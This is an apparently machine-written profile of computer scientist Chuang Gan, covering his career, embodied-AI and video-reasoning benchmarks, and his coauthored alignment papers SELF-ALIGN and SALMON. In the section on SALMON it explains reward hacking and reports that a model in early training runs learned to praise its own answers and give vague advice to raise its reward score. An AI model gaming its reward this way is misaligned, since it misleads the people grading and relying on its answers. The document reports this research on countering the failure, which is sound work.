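# Chuang Gan: career and research

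## Gan's career, posts and honors

Chuang Gan is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass Amherst). He mainly studies computer vision and embodied AI, meaning AI systems, such as robots, that perceive and act in a physical or simulated world. He earned his doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worked for several years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at a joint MIT-IBM laboratory, and joined the UMass Amherst faculty in 2023.

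People who follow AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their designers and users intend, are more likely to know Gan from a handful of papers about language models. Computer scientists usually list the senior researcher last, and Gan is the last of eight authors on the 2023 paper that introduced SELF-ALIGN, a method in which a language model follows a short list of written principles to write its own training answers. He later worked with three of the same authors, Zhiqing Sun, Yikang Shen and Yiming Yang, on whether human supervision on easy problems can teach a model to solve hard ones. Both projects start from the fact that human supervision is expensive and, on hard enough tasks, unreliable.

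Alignment is nonetheless a small part of Gan's research. His personal website, *Chuang Gan*, lists thirty papers for 2023, and only the SELF-ALIGN paper is about aligning a language model. Most of the others concern robots, physical simulation and vision.

### From Tsinghua to MIT

Gan did his doctorate in electrical and electronics engineering under Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a theoretical computer scientist and Turing Award winner. As a student, Gan published mostly on recognizing events and actions in video and writing captions for images. Tsinghua gave him its Outstanding Doctoral Thesis Award in 2018.

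He then went to MIT as a postdoctoral researcher with Antonio Torralba, who works on computer vision, Daniela Rus, a roboticist, and Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who studies how people learn from so little data. Gan gives no dates for this post, but he probably moved around the time of the thesis award, since Torralba and Tenenbaum first appear among his coauthors in 2018. Rus appears only in 2023. Their range of specialties fits Gan's description of his field as the meeting point of computer vision, AI, cognitive science and robotics.

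By August 2022 Gan was a principal research staff member at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and a research scientist at MIT, both in Cambridge, according to UMass Amherst's *CICS Announces the Hiring of Five New Faculty in 2022* (2022). Elsewhere his title at the lab is research manager. He may have moved from one title to the other or held both, but no dates are available to show which.

### The MIT-IBM lab and David Cox

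IBM and MIT announced the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in September 2017. IBM funded it under a ten-year commitment and placed its own researchers on the MIT campus to work with professors and students on shared projects. *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, published by the lab's successor, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, lists more than 210 projects involving over 150 MIT faculty members and over 200 IBM researchers. The projects led to more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and 61 patent disclosures. That output is strongly academic for a corporate lab, which helps explain how someone on its research staff could build the publication record of a professor.

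David Cox, a former Harvard professor, was the lab's first director on the IBM side. In an interview for IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, he recalled that AI research was already becoming "increasingly industry-dominated" because of the resources it required. A post at the lab let him work in industry without leaving academia altogether. He also said that people leave the lab with a good résumé for a faculty job, the route Gan took.

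Cox, the lab's IBM director, also wrote several papers with Gan, beginning with one in 2019 on tracking vehicles by sound. SELF-ALIGN has eight authors, including Cox, researchers at the lab and their university colleagues.

On April 29, 2026, IBM and MIT replaced the lab with the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. According to their joint announcement, which Sazinsky (2026) relayed to MIT students in *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, the new lab adds quantum computing to the old lab's AI research. Cox, who now heads IBM's language model research, continues to lead the lab with Aude Oliva of MIT.

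### UMass Amherst and present posts

On August 12, 2022, UMass Amherst announced Gan as one of five new tenure-track hires in its Manning College of Information and Computer Sciences. He was to start as an assistant professor in the fall of 2023. His research group there is the UMass Embodied AGI (artificial general intelligence) Lab. Its stated aim is to build agents that understand and interact with the world in a human-like way.

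Sources conflict on whether Gan still works at the MIT-IBM lab. His website describes him, in the present tense, as both a UMass faculty member and a research manager at the lab. An undated staff profile, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Chuang Gan*, also lists a post at each institution. But UMass Amherst's *Chuang Gan Receives NSF CAREER Award to Advance Embodied AI Research* says he joined the college in 2023 "after serving as" principal researcher and manager at the lab. In a speaker biography, Underline's *Chuang Gan*, Gan also suggests that his work at the lab is in the past, writing that he is an assistant professor at UMass and has been a research scientist at MIT and the lab.

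The UMass version better reflects Gan's current position. His website has no news after 2023, and a successor has since replaced the lab it names. The newest evidence is a robotics benchmark published in May 2026, *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which lists Gan as last author and UMass Amherst as his only affiliation. His website may well have been accurate when he last revised it, since he could have kept the lab post for a while after arriving in Amherst. It is not clear when that post ended.

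UMass Amherst's undated staff directory lists Gan as an assistant professor. None of these sources mentions a promotion, a company post or a move to another university, though a recent promotion is possible.

### Honors

Nearly all of Gan's personal honors date from his student years. The table combines the honors he lists himself with the later award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

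| Year | Awards and fellowships | Contest placings |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | 1st, TRECVID event detection and recounting |
| 2015 | National Scholarship, Chinese Ministry of Education | |
| 2016 | Microsoft Fellowship; Baidu Fellowship; Academic Rising Star finalist, Tsinghua | 3rd, ActivityNet classification |
| 2017 | Top Talented Graduate Student and Academic Rising Star finalist, Tsinghua | 1st, ActivityNet Kinetics; 3rd, YouTube-8M |
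| 2018 | Outstanding Doctoral Thesis Award and Excellent Graduate Student, Tsinghua | 1st, ActivityNet AVA; 2nd, Moments in Time |
| 2025 or later | NSF CAREER award | |

All the contests are about video. In TRECVID, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, entrants build systems that search large collections of footage for a given kind of event and point to the evidence for each match. The ActivityNet contests test how well a program recognizes what people are doing in a clip. These placings are good evidence of Gan's standing in video recognition in the 2010s, but they have no bearing on his later work with language models.

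The CAREER award goes to early-career faculty, and UMass Amherst counts it among the NSF's most prestigious honors. Gan's is worth $599,814 and supports a project on the physical and social intelligence of embodied agents, along with a new graduate course on the subject. The announcement is undated, but Gan's group lists the award above its acceptances for a 2025 vision conference in its latest news, which suggests a date of mid-2025 or later.

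### Public statements on AI risk

In the same announcement, Gan said his research aims to build general-purpose agents that deal with the physical world and other intelligent beings "as flexibly as humans". He added that his approach borrows from cognitive science, which explains human adaptability by people's mental models. The announcement, his website and his speaker biography contain no view from him on whether such agents would be dangerous or how governments should regulate them.

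The alignment papers take positions, for example on how much human supervision a model needs, but these belong to all the coauthors. It would be a mistake to read a paper with eight authors as Gan's personal opinion about AI risk.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

The alignment papers change particular steps in the usual process of training a language model, so it helps to know the whole process.

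Developers begin with a base model, which they have trained only to predict text. It estimates which word or word fragment comes next in a passage, and it can continue any document by repeating this step. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to be helpful. If a user types a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

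The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example questions with good answers and train the model further on these, so that it learns to continue a question with an answer. The method is simple, but the answers have to come from somewhere. Traditionally, people wrote them, which was expensive, or developers copied them from a stronger model that had already gone through the same process.

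It is often easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, and the next step exploits this. People look at two answers to the same question and choose the better. Developers then train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score, to agree with these choices. In the common formulation, if answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is

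P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded human choices as closely as possible.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model produces answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model:

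objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model only approximates human judgment. A language model optimized hard enough against the reward model will produce answers that score well but that people would not like, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

Gan co-wrote *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which addresses this failure in models that handle images as well as text. The team asked people to compare two responses and pick the one with more hallucination, meaning claims that the image does not support. They gave the resulting reward model extra facts, such as image captions and the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, to make it harder to exploit. Their multimodal model improved on the alternatives by 60%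 on a hallucination benchmark they built themselves. This result is encouraging, though it is weaker evidence than one from an outside test.

Rewards can now come from automatic checks as well as human preference. A computer can often check the final answer to a mathematics problem, or run a program to see whether it works. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such checks are one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Because a correct final answer can still rest on a faulty argument, some researchers use a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution as well as the result.

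Supervised fine-tuning is still used in this newer style of training. In *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), again with Gan as last author, note that some models improve quickly under reinforcement learning while others need far more data. Their program searches for useful patterns of reasoning and builds fine-tuning examples around them before reinforcement learning begins. Models prepared this way did better on mathematics and logic tests.

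### What embodied AI means

A language model can work entirely in text, while an embodied agent has a real or simulated body. It repeatedly observes a scene and chooses a movement, which changes what it perceives next. Mistakes can accumulate, since a robot that knocks over a cup must then deal with the fallen cup.

Definitions of embodied AI vary in breadth. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for AI integrated with physical systems such as robots, drones and vehicles. UMass Amherst also includes virtual agents, which suits Gan's research better because much of it takes place in simulators, programs that compute how objects would move, bend or spill. Researchers can run many trials in a simulator without breaking equipment, but a skill learned there may fail on a real machine.

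Many embodied agents also rely on a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. An agent with a good world model can compare several plans before it moves. In a task that Lin and colleagues describe, a robot must pinch a bank card that is lying flat on a table, where the gripper cannot get hold of it. The instruction doesn't hint at a solution, but a robot that can predict the effect of a push may discover that it can slide the card partly over the table's edge and grip the overhanging part.

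## Vision, physical reasoning and embodied agents

Gan's doctoral research was about recognizing events in video without paying people to label thousands of clips. In *You Lead, We Exceed*, Gan, Yao and colleagues collected training examples from the web instead. Search results are cheap but messy. A ten-minute video returned for "birthday party" may show the party for only thirty seconds. The team trained a network on frames from such videos and used it to pick out relevant web images. They then trained it further on those images, which helped it cut the irrelevant stretches from the videos. Gan and colleagues (2016) reported 74.4% accuracy on UCF101, a standard set of human action clips, with no human-labeled examples. A second paper from that year, *Webly-Supervised Video Recognition by Mutually Voting for Relevant Web Images*, describes a similar system that also outputs only a label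 and is trained on the web images and video frames that match each other.

### CLEVRER: reasoning about collisions

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, or standard test, of whether a program can work out why an object in a video moved and where it will go next. A program can label a clip "billiards" without being able to do either. Yi and Gan contributed equally to the paper, which appeared in 2020 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

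The benchmark consists of 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop, with about 305,000 questions. A physics engine generated the motion, so the researchers knew the exact path of every object. They kept the scenes plain, with two materials, eight colors and no two identical objects in a video. Failures are therefore more likely to come from a model's reasoning than from its vision.

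| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | How many metal objects are moving when the video ends? |
| Explanatory | 33,811 | What is responsible for a particular collision? |
| Predictive | 14,298 | What will happen next? |
| Counterfactual | 37,253 | Without the gray object, which event will happen? |

Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The other questions come with a list of options, two for predictive questions and up to four for the rest. A model must judge every option correctly to get the question right. For the predictive questions, the team simulated seven seconds of motion and showed only the first five.

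In the narrow sense used here, one event is "responsible" for another if a chain of events on shared objects leads from the first to the second. If a sphere hits a cube and the cube then hits a cylinder, the first collision counts as a cause of the second, even if the cube would have hit the cylinder anyway. Counterfactual questions better test causation in the everyday sense, because a model has to work out what would have happened otherwise.

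Yi and colleagues also built a model, Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning (NS-DR), which divides the job into four parts. A neural network finds the objects in each frame and labels their shape, color and material. A second network, a learned substitute for a physics engine, represents the objects and their relations as a graph and predicts how the objects will move and collide. A third translates the question into a short program. The fourth part is ordinary Python code that runs this program on the objects and events.

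For the question about moving metal objects, the program selects the metal objects, keeps those still moving at the end and counts them. For the question about the gray object, the second network predicts the motion again without that object. The program then checks each option, such as a collision between the cube and the red object, against the new predictions. A researcher can inspect every step and find the one that went wrong, which is much harder with a network that goes straight from video to answer.

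NS-DR scored 88.1% on descriptive questions, compared with 86.4% for the best existing model. Its lead was much larger on the other three kinds of question, although it got only 42.2% of counterfactual questions right. Yi and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of predicting motion far ahead. They call NS-DR an oracle model because it needed extra training material: 4,000 frames with every object outlined and labeled, and 1,000 questions with their programs. They acknowledge that such material is hard to get for real-world video.

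### CLEVRER in 2026

The review *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) credits CLEVRER with founding a new subfield of physical reasoning. General-purpose models have since caught up with much of what NS-DR could do. In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 1,000 of the CLEVRER videos, leaving out the descriptive questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat NS-DR's scores on two of the three remaining question types and nearly matched its score on the third.

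Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did better still in *Asking the World* with an agent that uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to build a simulation of each video. The agent adjusts the simulation until the objects move as they do on screen, then runs experiments in it, such as removing an object. The table gives the percentage of questions each system got right.

| Kind of question | Random guessing, 2019 | Best rival to NS-DR, 2019 | NS-DR, 2019 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Agent of Zeng and colleagues, 2026 |
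|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 29.2 | 86.4 | 88.1 | – | – |
| Explanatory | 8.1 | 23.7 | 79.6 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
| Predictive | 25.5 | 48.9 | 68.7 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Counterfactual | 10.3 | 25.1 | 42.2 | 51.3 | 75.2 |

The comparison across years is rough because the 2019 systems were trained on CLEVRER and evaluated on its official test set, while the 2026 systems had no such training and were evaluated on questions from the validation set. GPT-5.5 was also given only eight frames of each video, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

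Still, the general design of NS-DR seems to have lasted better than the model. Zeng and colleagues' agent also handles perception, simulation and answering separately. Its biggest lead over GPT-5.5 is 24 points, on counterfactual questions, where simulation should help most.

Even small models now do well after fine-tuning. One small video-language model, described in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), judged about 91% of individual answers correctly. There is also some reason to doubt the explanatory questions, because some answers must be guessable from the wording, despite the original team's efforts to prevent this. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash got 27% of these questions right without the video, slightly more than NS-DR's best rival got with it in 2019.

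CLEVRER remains useful for comparing methods. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), for example, used it to evaluate a new kind of world model and found the largest gains on counterfactual questions. But it is no longer a good guide to the limits of physical reasoning. Physion++, a 2023 benchmark that Gan lists among his papers, is much harder for current systems. A model has to predict whether objects will touch, which depends on properties such as friction and mass that it can infer only from how the objects move. GPT-5.5 scored 58.1% and Yang and colleagues' own system scored 59.6%, a difference of six scenes out of 384. Guessing would score about 50%.

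Gan, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) built *ThreeDWorld*, a simulator in which an agent can act, for example by opening boxes and picking things up, whereas a model answering CLEVRER questions only observes. It simulates cloth, liquids, and both soft and rigid objects. Gan was first author of the paper when it appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

### 3D-LLM: feeding a room to a language model

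A household agent needs information about where things are and what people do with them. By 2023, language models had already learned a good deal about how people use objects, but they took in only text or flat images. In *3D-LLM*, Hong, Zhen and colleagues (2023) found a way to give them a whole 3D scene as input. Gan was the last author of the paper, which was a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS 2023.

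The main obstacle was a shortage of data. The web has many images with captions but very few 3D scenes with descriptions, so the team adapted models that other researchers had trained on images. They rendered each scene from several viewpoints. An image encoder then turned each part of each picture into features, which are lists of numbers that represent what is there, and the team attached these features to the matching points in 3D space. A point on a chair therefore has features similar to those of a chair in a photograph.

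Because the format is the same, an existing vision-language model such as BLIP-2 can take these features as input. A small network inside BLIP-2 condenses them into a fixed-size input for the language model, however many points the scene has. The team trained this network and left most of the language model unchanged.

The model also needs each point's location, so Hong and colleagues added an encoding of the point's x, y and z coordinates to its features. They also gave the language model new vocabulary for locations, so that it can identify an object by the six numbers that define a box around it.

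ChatGPT wrote much of 3D-LLM's training data, which totaled more than 300,000 examples. In one method, it received a list of the objects in a room and their positions, and wrote dialogues or step-by-step plans about them. In another, it wrote questions for BLIP-2 about pictures of a scene from different angles, then combined the answers into a description. The scenes came from existing collections of scanned rooms and 3D objects. This was a cheap way to get a lot of data, but a text-only model working from coordinates can easily misinterpret a room, and 3D-LLM may have learned some of its mistakes.

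The main test was ScanQA, a set of questions about scanned rooms. The best version of 3D-LLM scored 39.3 on BLEU-1, which roughly measures how many of the words in an answer also appear in a reference answer. The previous best score was 30.2. Hong and colleagues call this a large margin, but the model gave an exactly matching answer 20.5% of the time, against 21.0% for the earlier system. On a separate set of test questions it fell further behind, at 19.1% against 23.5%. Exact matching is harsh because it counts a correct answer in different words as wrong. These results show that 3D-LLM's answers were worded more like the reference answers, but they don't show that the answers were more often correct.

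There is better evidence that the 3D features themselves helped. When the team trained the same underlying model on ordinary pictures from several angles, the model scored only 29.7 on BLEU-1 and 13.6% on exact match.

On a second benchmark, 3DMV-VQA, the best version of 3D-LLM scored 58.6% overall. The previous best was 57.7%, set by 3D-CLR, a system from Gan and several of the same coauthors that reasons with explicit programs, much as NS-DR does. 3D-CLR was clearly better at counting objects, with 41.3% against 32.4%, but 3D-LLM was far more versatile because its language model also let it hold a conversation or plan a task.

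Later researchers simplified the method in *LLaVA-3D* (2024) by adding 3D coordinates directly to the image patches that an existing vision-language model uses.

### The UMass program

3D-LLM can describe a room and propose a plan, but another system has to carry out the plan. Gan's group, the UMass Embodied AGI Lab, works on both kinds of system. It lists five research areas: embodied foundation models, spatial intelligence, physical intelligence, social intelligence and generative robot agents.

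Gan's CAREER project, "Modeling Physical and Social Worlds for Embodied General Intelligence," overlaps with most of these. According to UMass Amherst, today's agents fail outside familiar settings because they have a poor grasp of physical space and cope badly with open-ended social situations, particularly those involving several people. Gan proposes combining physics engines with generative models. A physics engine follows known laws, but someone has to set up each scene. A generative model can produce endless scenes but may get the physics wrong.

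According to UMass Amherst, Gan's group will use the project to build simulation tools that expand agents' physical skills. The group will also improve how agents interact with people and make prototypes for practical uses such as assistive robotics. Gan received the five-year CAREER grant in the 2025–26 academic year, so it is too early to judge the results.

*TesserAct* (Zhen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from shortly before the award, is a good example of the physical side of Gan's work. It presents a world model for robots that makes its predictions in 3D. Gan was again the last author, and the paper appeared at ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference. Most earlier world models for robots predicted ordinary video, in which an object may change size from one frame to the next and a robot cannot easily tell how far to reach.

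TesserAct starts from an image of the scene and a written instruction, such as to pick up an apple. It generates a short video with two extra layers, one for the distance to each visible point and one for the direction each surface faces. An algorithm then converts the video into a moving 3D scene. Finally, another network works out how the robot should move to get from the current scene to the predicted one:

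robot movement = f(current scene, predicted next scene, instruction)

The team further trained CogVideoX, an existing video generator, on 80,000 simulated robot videos and about 200,000 real videos of robots and human hands. The simulator supplied exact distances for the simulated videos, and other models estimated the distances in the real ones.

Zhen and colleagues gave TesserAct 100 attempts at each of nine tasks in a simulator. It outperformed a comparable system based on flat video on seven of them, including opening a drawer (80% against 67%). It did slightly worse at opening a microwave (70% against 72%) and at a task with a weighing scale (62% against 68%), possibly because a flat image already contains enough information for these. The average was 65% against 61%. Zhen and colleagues call the improvement significant, which seems too strong, because most of the gaps on individual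 tasks are small enough to be chance and the robot tasks were all simulated.

The method also captures only the surfaces that face the camera, as the authors point out. One newer world model, presented in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026), predicts the scene directly in 3D, can show it from new viewpoints, and simulates touch as well as sight.

### RoboWits: when the obvious solution fails

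Lin and colleagues, whose bank card task came up earlier, designed their RoboWits benchmark to test whether a robot can change its approach when the obvious one stops working. AI agents wrote 30 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, then altered them without changing their goals, making 200 tasks in all. Some alterations block the original solution and make another one possible. Others add a tempting object that doesn't work, such as a soft board that looks rigid, or clutter the table.

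The main results cover ten of the original tasks and their altered versions. The first three systems in the table learned from 50 human demonstrations of the original tasks. Two of them, π0 and π0.5, are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The systems in the last three rows were not trained on these demonstrations.

| System | Success on original tasks | Success on altered tasks |
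|---|---|---|
| ACT, trained from scratch | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| π0 | 13.4% | 9.3% |
| π0.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o planner, perfect movements | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o planner, scripted controller | 7.0% | 4.8% |

Every system did worse on the altered tasks, but the robot models had also done poorly on the originals. π0 failed every attempt at five of the ten original tasks, and nearly two-thirds of its successes came from a single task involving dominoes, where its success rate fell from 86% to 57.5% after the alterations. Lin and colleagues report that the alterations still lower performance with more demonstrations and on a real robot.

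They interpret the drop as a failure to reason and adapt, which is probably part of the explanation. But they also acknowledge that an altered task may require a movement, such as scooping, that never appeared in the demonstrations, so a robot with a good plan could still fail because it lacks the skill. The GPT-4o results suggest that movement is a large part of the problem. The planner was given the exact position of every object, and it succeeded on 61% of attempts at the original tasks when the simulator carried out each step perfectly, but on 7% when a scripted controller did. Even with perfect movements, though, its success rate fell by about a quarter on the altered tasks, which a missing motor skill cannot explain.

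GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did far better than the specialized robot models while using the same cameras and controls. Cost limited it to ten attempts at each original task and five at each altered one, so it is uncertain how much its performance dropped on the altered tasks. Its results varied widely from task to task. It aligned blocks in 90% of attempts at the original version, but it never built a tower of balls, and it often didn't use the supporting rings that would have made such tasks easier.

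## Aligning a language model with sixteen written principles

Zhiqing Sun, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead author of the SELF-ALIGN paper. He wrote it with Yiming Yang, a professor there, and with Cox, Gan and four others.

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to make an assistant from a base model and a short list of rules, without large numbers of human labels or answers copied from an aligned model. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 77,000 labels. Alpaca learned from 52,000 answers by an OpenAI model, and Vicuna from 70,000 of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Copying is cheap, but it still depends on the human supervision used to train the original model.

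Sun joined OpenAI in June 2024, worked on ChatGPT's agent features, and moved to Meta's superintelligence lab in July 2025, according to IQ Wiki's *Zhiqing Sun*. He was still there that October. Yang seems to have stayed at Carnegie Mellon, where doctoral student Shengyu Feng named Yang as adviser in late 2025.

### The four stages of SELF-ALIGN

The team started with LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. They supplied 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples, which came to fewer than 300 lines of text. They called the finished assistant Dromedary.

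In the first stage, the base model wrote questions. It was given some of 175 sample tasks and continued the list with new ones, a method called Self-Instruct that other researchers had developed. The team added 20 kinds of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those that require legal expertise or knowledge of future events. The base model proposed topics for each kind and then wrote questions about them. Self-Instruct produced about 267,000 questions, and the team's addition produced about 99,000.

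The second stage produces the answers. The prompt begins with all 16 principles, which have names such as "ethical," "candor," "step-by-step" and "dated knowledge." It then gives the five examples, in which an assistant writes "internal thoughts" about which principles apply before it answers.

In one example, the user asks who the US president is in 2025. In its thoughts, the assistant notes that the question is about 2025 but its knowledge ends in 2021, so it should follow rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge). It then tells the user that it can't predict the answer, says that Joe Biden was president when its knowledge ended, and recommends checking a current source.

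The researchers wrote this example themselves, including the thoughts. The base model continues the pattern, so when a new question follows the five examples, the most likely continuation is a note on the relevant rules and then an answer that fits them. No training has taken place yet. After filtering out poor answers, the team had 258,878 question-answer pairs.

The third stage, "principle engraving," is supervised fine-tuning on those pairs. The team left out the principles, the examples and the internal thoughts, so the model learned to give the kind of answer the principles had produced from the question alone. This shortens each prompt by about 1,700 tokens, or word fragments. Sun and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment tests than the base model with the full prompt.

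But the model's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a relevant Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. In the last stage, "verbose cloning," the team prompted the model to answer at length and fine-tuned the base model on the resulting 358,777 answers.

### The comparison with Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a 2022 Anthropic method that also used written principles, partly inspired the 16 rules. In that method, the model first answers, then receives a rule, criticizes its answer against it and writes a revised version, which becomes training material. Given the question about 2025, a model trained this way might name a president, state in its critique that it lacked the information to answer, and then correct itself. In SELF-ALIGN, the model has to pick out the relevant rules before it writes anything.

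The more important difference is that Constitutional AI needs a model that can already follow instructions and criticize text, while SELF-ALIGN needs only a base model, because the five examples show it what to do. Anthropic got its starting model through RLHF, which requires human labels.

SELF-ALIGN has to fit all its rules in the prompt at once, whereas Constitutional AI can apply its rules one at a time, and Anthropic's Claude had at least 58 in 2023. SELF-ALIGN's 16 principles and five examples took up about 1,800 tokens, so the team limited each answer to 256 tokens. That limit may be one reason the model learned to be brief. SELF-ALIGN also doesn't have the model check its answer for mistakes, and Sun and colleagues suggest adding Anthropic's self-critique in future work.

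### How well Dromedary did

In one test, HHH Eval, a model chooses the better of two answers in about 200 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table shows the share of correct choices.

| Category | LLaMA-65B | Dromedary before verbose cloning | Dromedary, final | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
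| Honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

An overall score of 0.83 is impressive for so little human input, but almost all of the improvement is in harmlessness. Each category has only about 50 comparisons, so the gains in helpfulness and honesty are roughly one comparison each.

The sample answers fit this pattern. When someone asked how to get into another person's online accounts, Alpaca listed ways to do it, while Dromedary declined and explained that it was illegal. Dromedary did much worse on "Can you trust Asians?" It offered no definitive answer, then listed poll figures on how Americans regard Asians without challenging the question.

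Dromedary did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false claims. When it wrote its own answers, 61% were truthful and informative, compared with 53% for LLaMA-65B and 84% for Vicuna. Vicuna had only 13 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Dromedary, so copying ChatGPT was more effective where it was available.

Dromedary set a record of 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, ahead of GPT-4. But Sun and colleagues used a modified ranking method, asking the model whether each option was true or false and comparing its confidence across the options. They took GPT-4's scores from OpenAI's report. Some of the lead could therefore come from the scoring method, so I wouldn't read the record as evidence that Dromedary was more truthful than GPT-4.

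Verbose cloning improved the written answers but lowered several multiple-choice scores, including the overall HHH score. The team called this a "verbose tax" and could not explain it.

GPT-4 judged open-ended conversation and preferred Dromedary to Alpaca and to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but not to ChatGPT or Vicuna. The paper has no human evaluation, which is a serious gap for an assistant meant to be useful to people. The team also didn't remove principles one at a time to see which of the 16 mattered.

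The team also reported that Dromedary sometimes invented information, against its own rules, and that principles can conflict in ways that are hard to predict. They had brainstormed the list themselves and did not regard any single set of principles as "globally appropriate." They wanted ethicists and affected communities to help write future versions.

### SALMON: giving the principles to the reward model

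SELF-ALIGN uses no reinforcement learning. The same eight authors added it five months later in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). *SALMON* addresses the expense of preventing reward hacking in ordinary RLHF, where developers have to keep collecting new human preferences as the language model changes. Meta collected them weekly while training LLaMA-2-Chat, which used more than 1.4 million preference labels in all.

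SALMON's reward model takes a list of written principles as input, along with the question and answer:

score = r(question, answer, principles)

Developers can then change what earns a high score by editing the list, without collecting new labels or retraining the reward model.

To make the training data, the team had a model that had already gone through SELF-ALIGN write two answers, A and B, to each of about 9,800 prompts. The same model then judged which answer better satisfied a given principle:

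preference for A = log P(model chooses A) − log P(model chooses B)

Suppose the model gives answer A an 80% chance and answer B a 20% chance. The preference is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Models often favor whichever answer comes first, so the team also swapped the order and averaged the two results. If A's chance falls to 60% after the swap, the second preference is about 0.4 and the average is about 0.9.

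Each training example for the reward model includes several principles chosen at random, and the one with the largest preference gap between the two answers decides the label. If answer A is far more concise and answer B is slightly more honest, the label is A. The team also wrote an opposite for every principle and sometimes substituted it. Replacing the principle that favors concise answers with one that favors evasive answers changes the label to B. The reward model therefore has to use the principles and can't succeed just by learning which answers are generally good.

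This proved useful against reward hacking. In early runs, the language model learned to give high-level advice instead of concrete solutions, to praise its own answers at the end, and to add unnecessary examples after solving a math problem. The team wrote a rule against each habit and added the three rules to the reward model's input, keeping the same reward model. Sun and colleagues describe the effect as marked. A person still has to notice and describe each bad habit, so the approach would probably work less well against subtle errors than against open self-praise.

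The resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, used the larger LLaMA-2-70B as its base model, with six worked examples and 31 principles across the two methods. It scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10. LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had built from the same base model, scored 6.9, and ChatGPT scored 7.9. An improved version of SELF-ALIGN was enough to match LLaMA-2-Chat's 6.9, and reinforcement learning with SALMON then raised the score to 7.4. Reinforcement learning also raised Dromedary-2's share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 75% to 84%.

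The results call for caution because the team again left human evaluation to future work, and the reinforcement learning included a hand-set bonus for length, which may have helped with an automated judge. SALMON avoided the cost of collecting new labels, but it still relied on human judgment. The team first trained the reward model on existing data that included 160,000 human preferences collected by Anthropic. The paper therefore goes too far when it lists Dromedary-2 as using zero preference labels in its comparison of AI systems, and when it claims to have definitively confirmed that AI feedback can replace human feedback.

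### Reward models that follow written principles

The SALMON team released its code and the finished assistant but, as Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything*, not the reward model or its training data. The team also never systematically tested whether the reward model could follow unfamiliar principles. That ability matters because a reward model limited to the rules in its training data offers little of the promised flexibility.

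Yu and colleagues built a test of it, RABench, with 50 principles and about 1,000 rankings of answers. Four language models produced the rankings and people checked them. Conventional reward models agreed with 63% to 71% of the pairwise rankings. RewardAnything, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 150 other principles, agreed with 82%, about the same as GPT-4.1, a much more general model.

RewardAnything was trained with reinforcement learning and writes out its reasoning before it scores. When the team used supervised fine-tuning on the same data instead, accuracy fell to 62%, below the underlying model's 71% without extra training. The team says this version resembles SALMON, but the resemblance is loose because SALMON's reward model learned from pairs of answers and outputs a single number. The result therefore gives reason to doubt SALMON's training method but does not directly test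 it.

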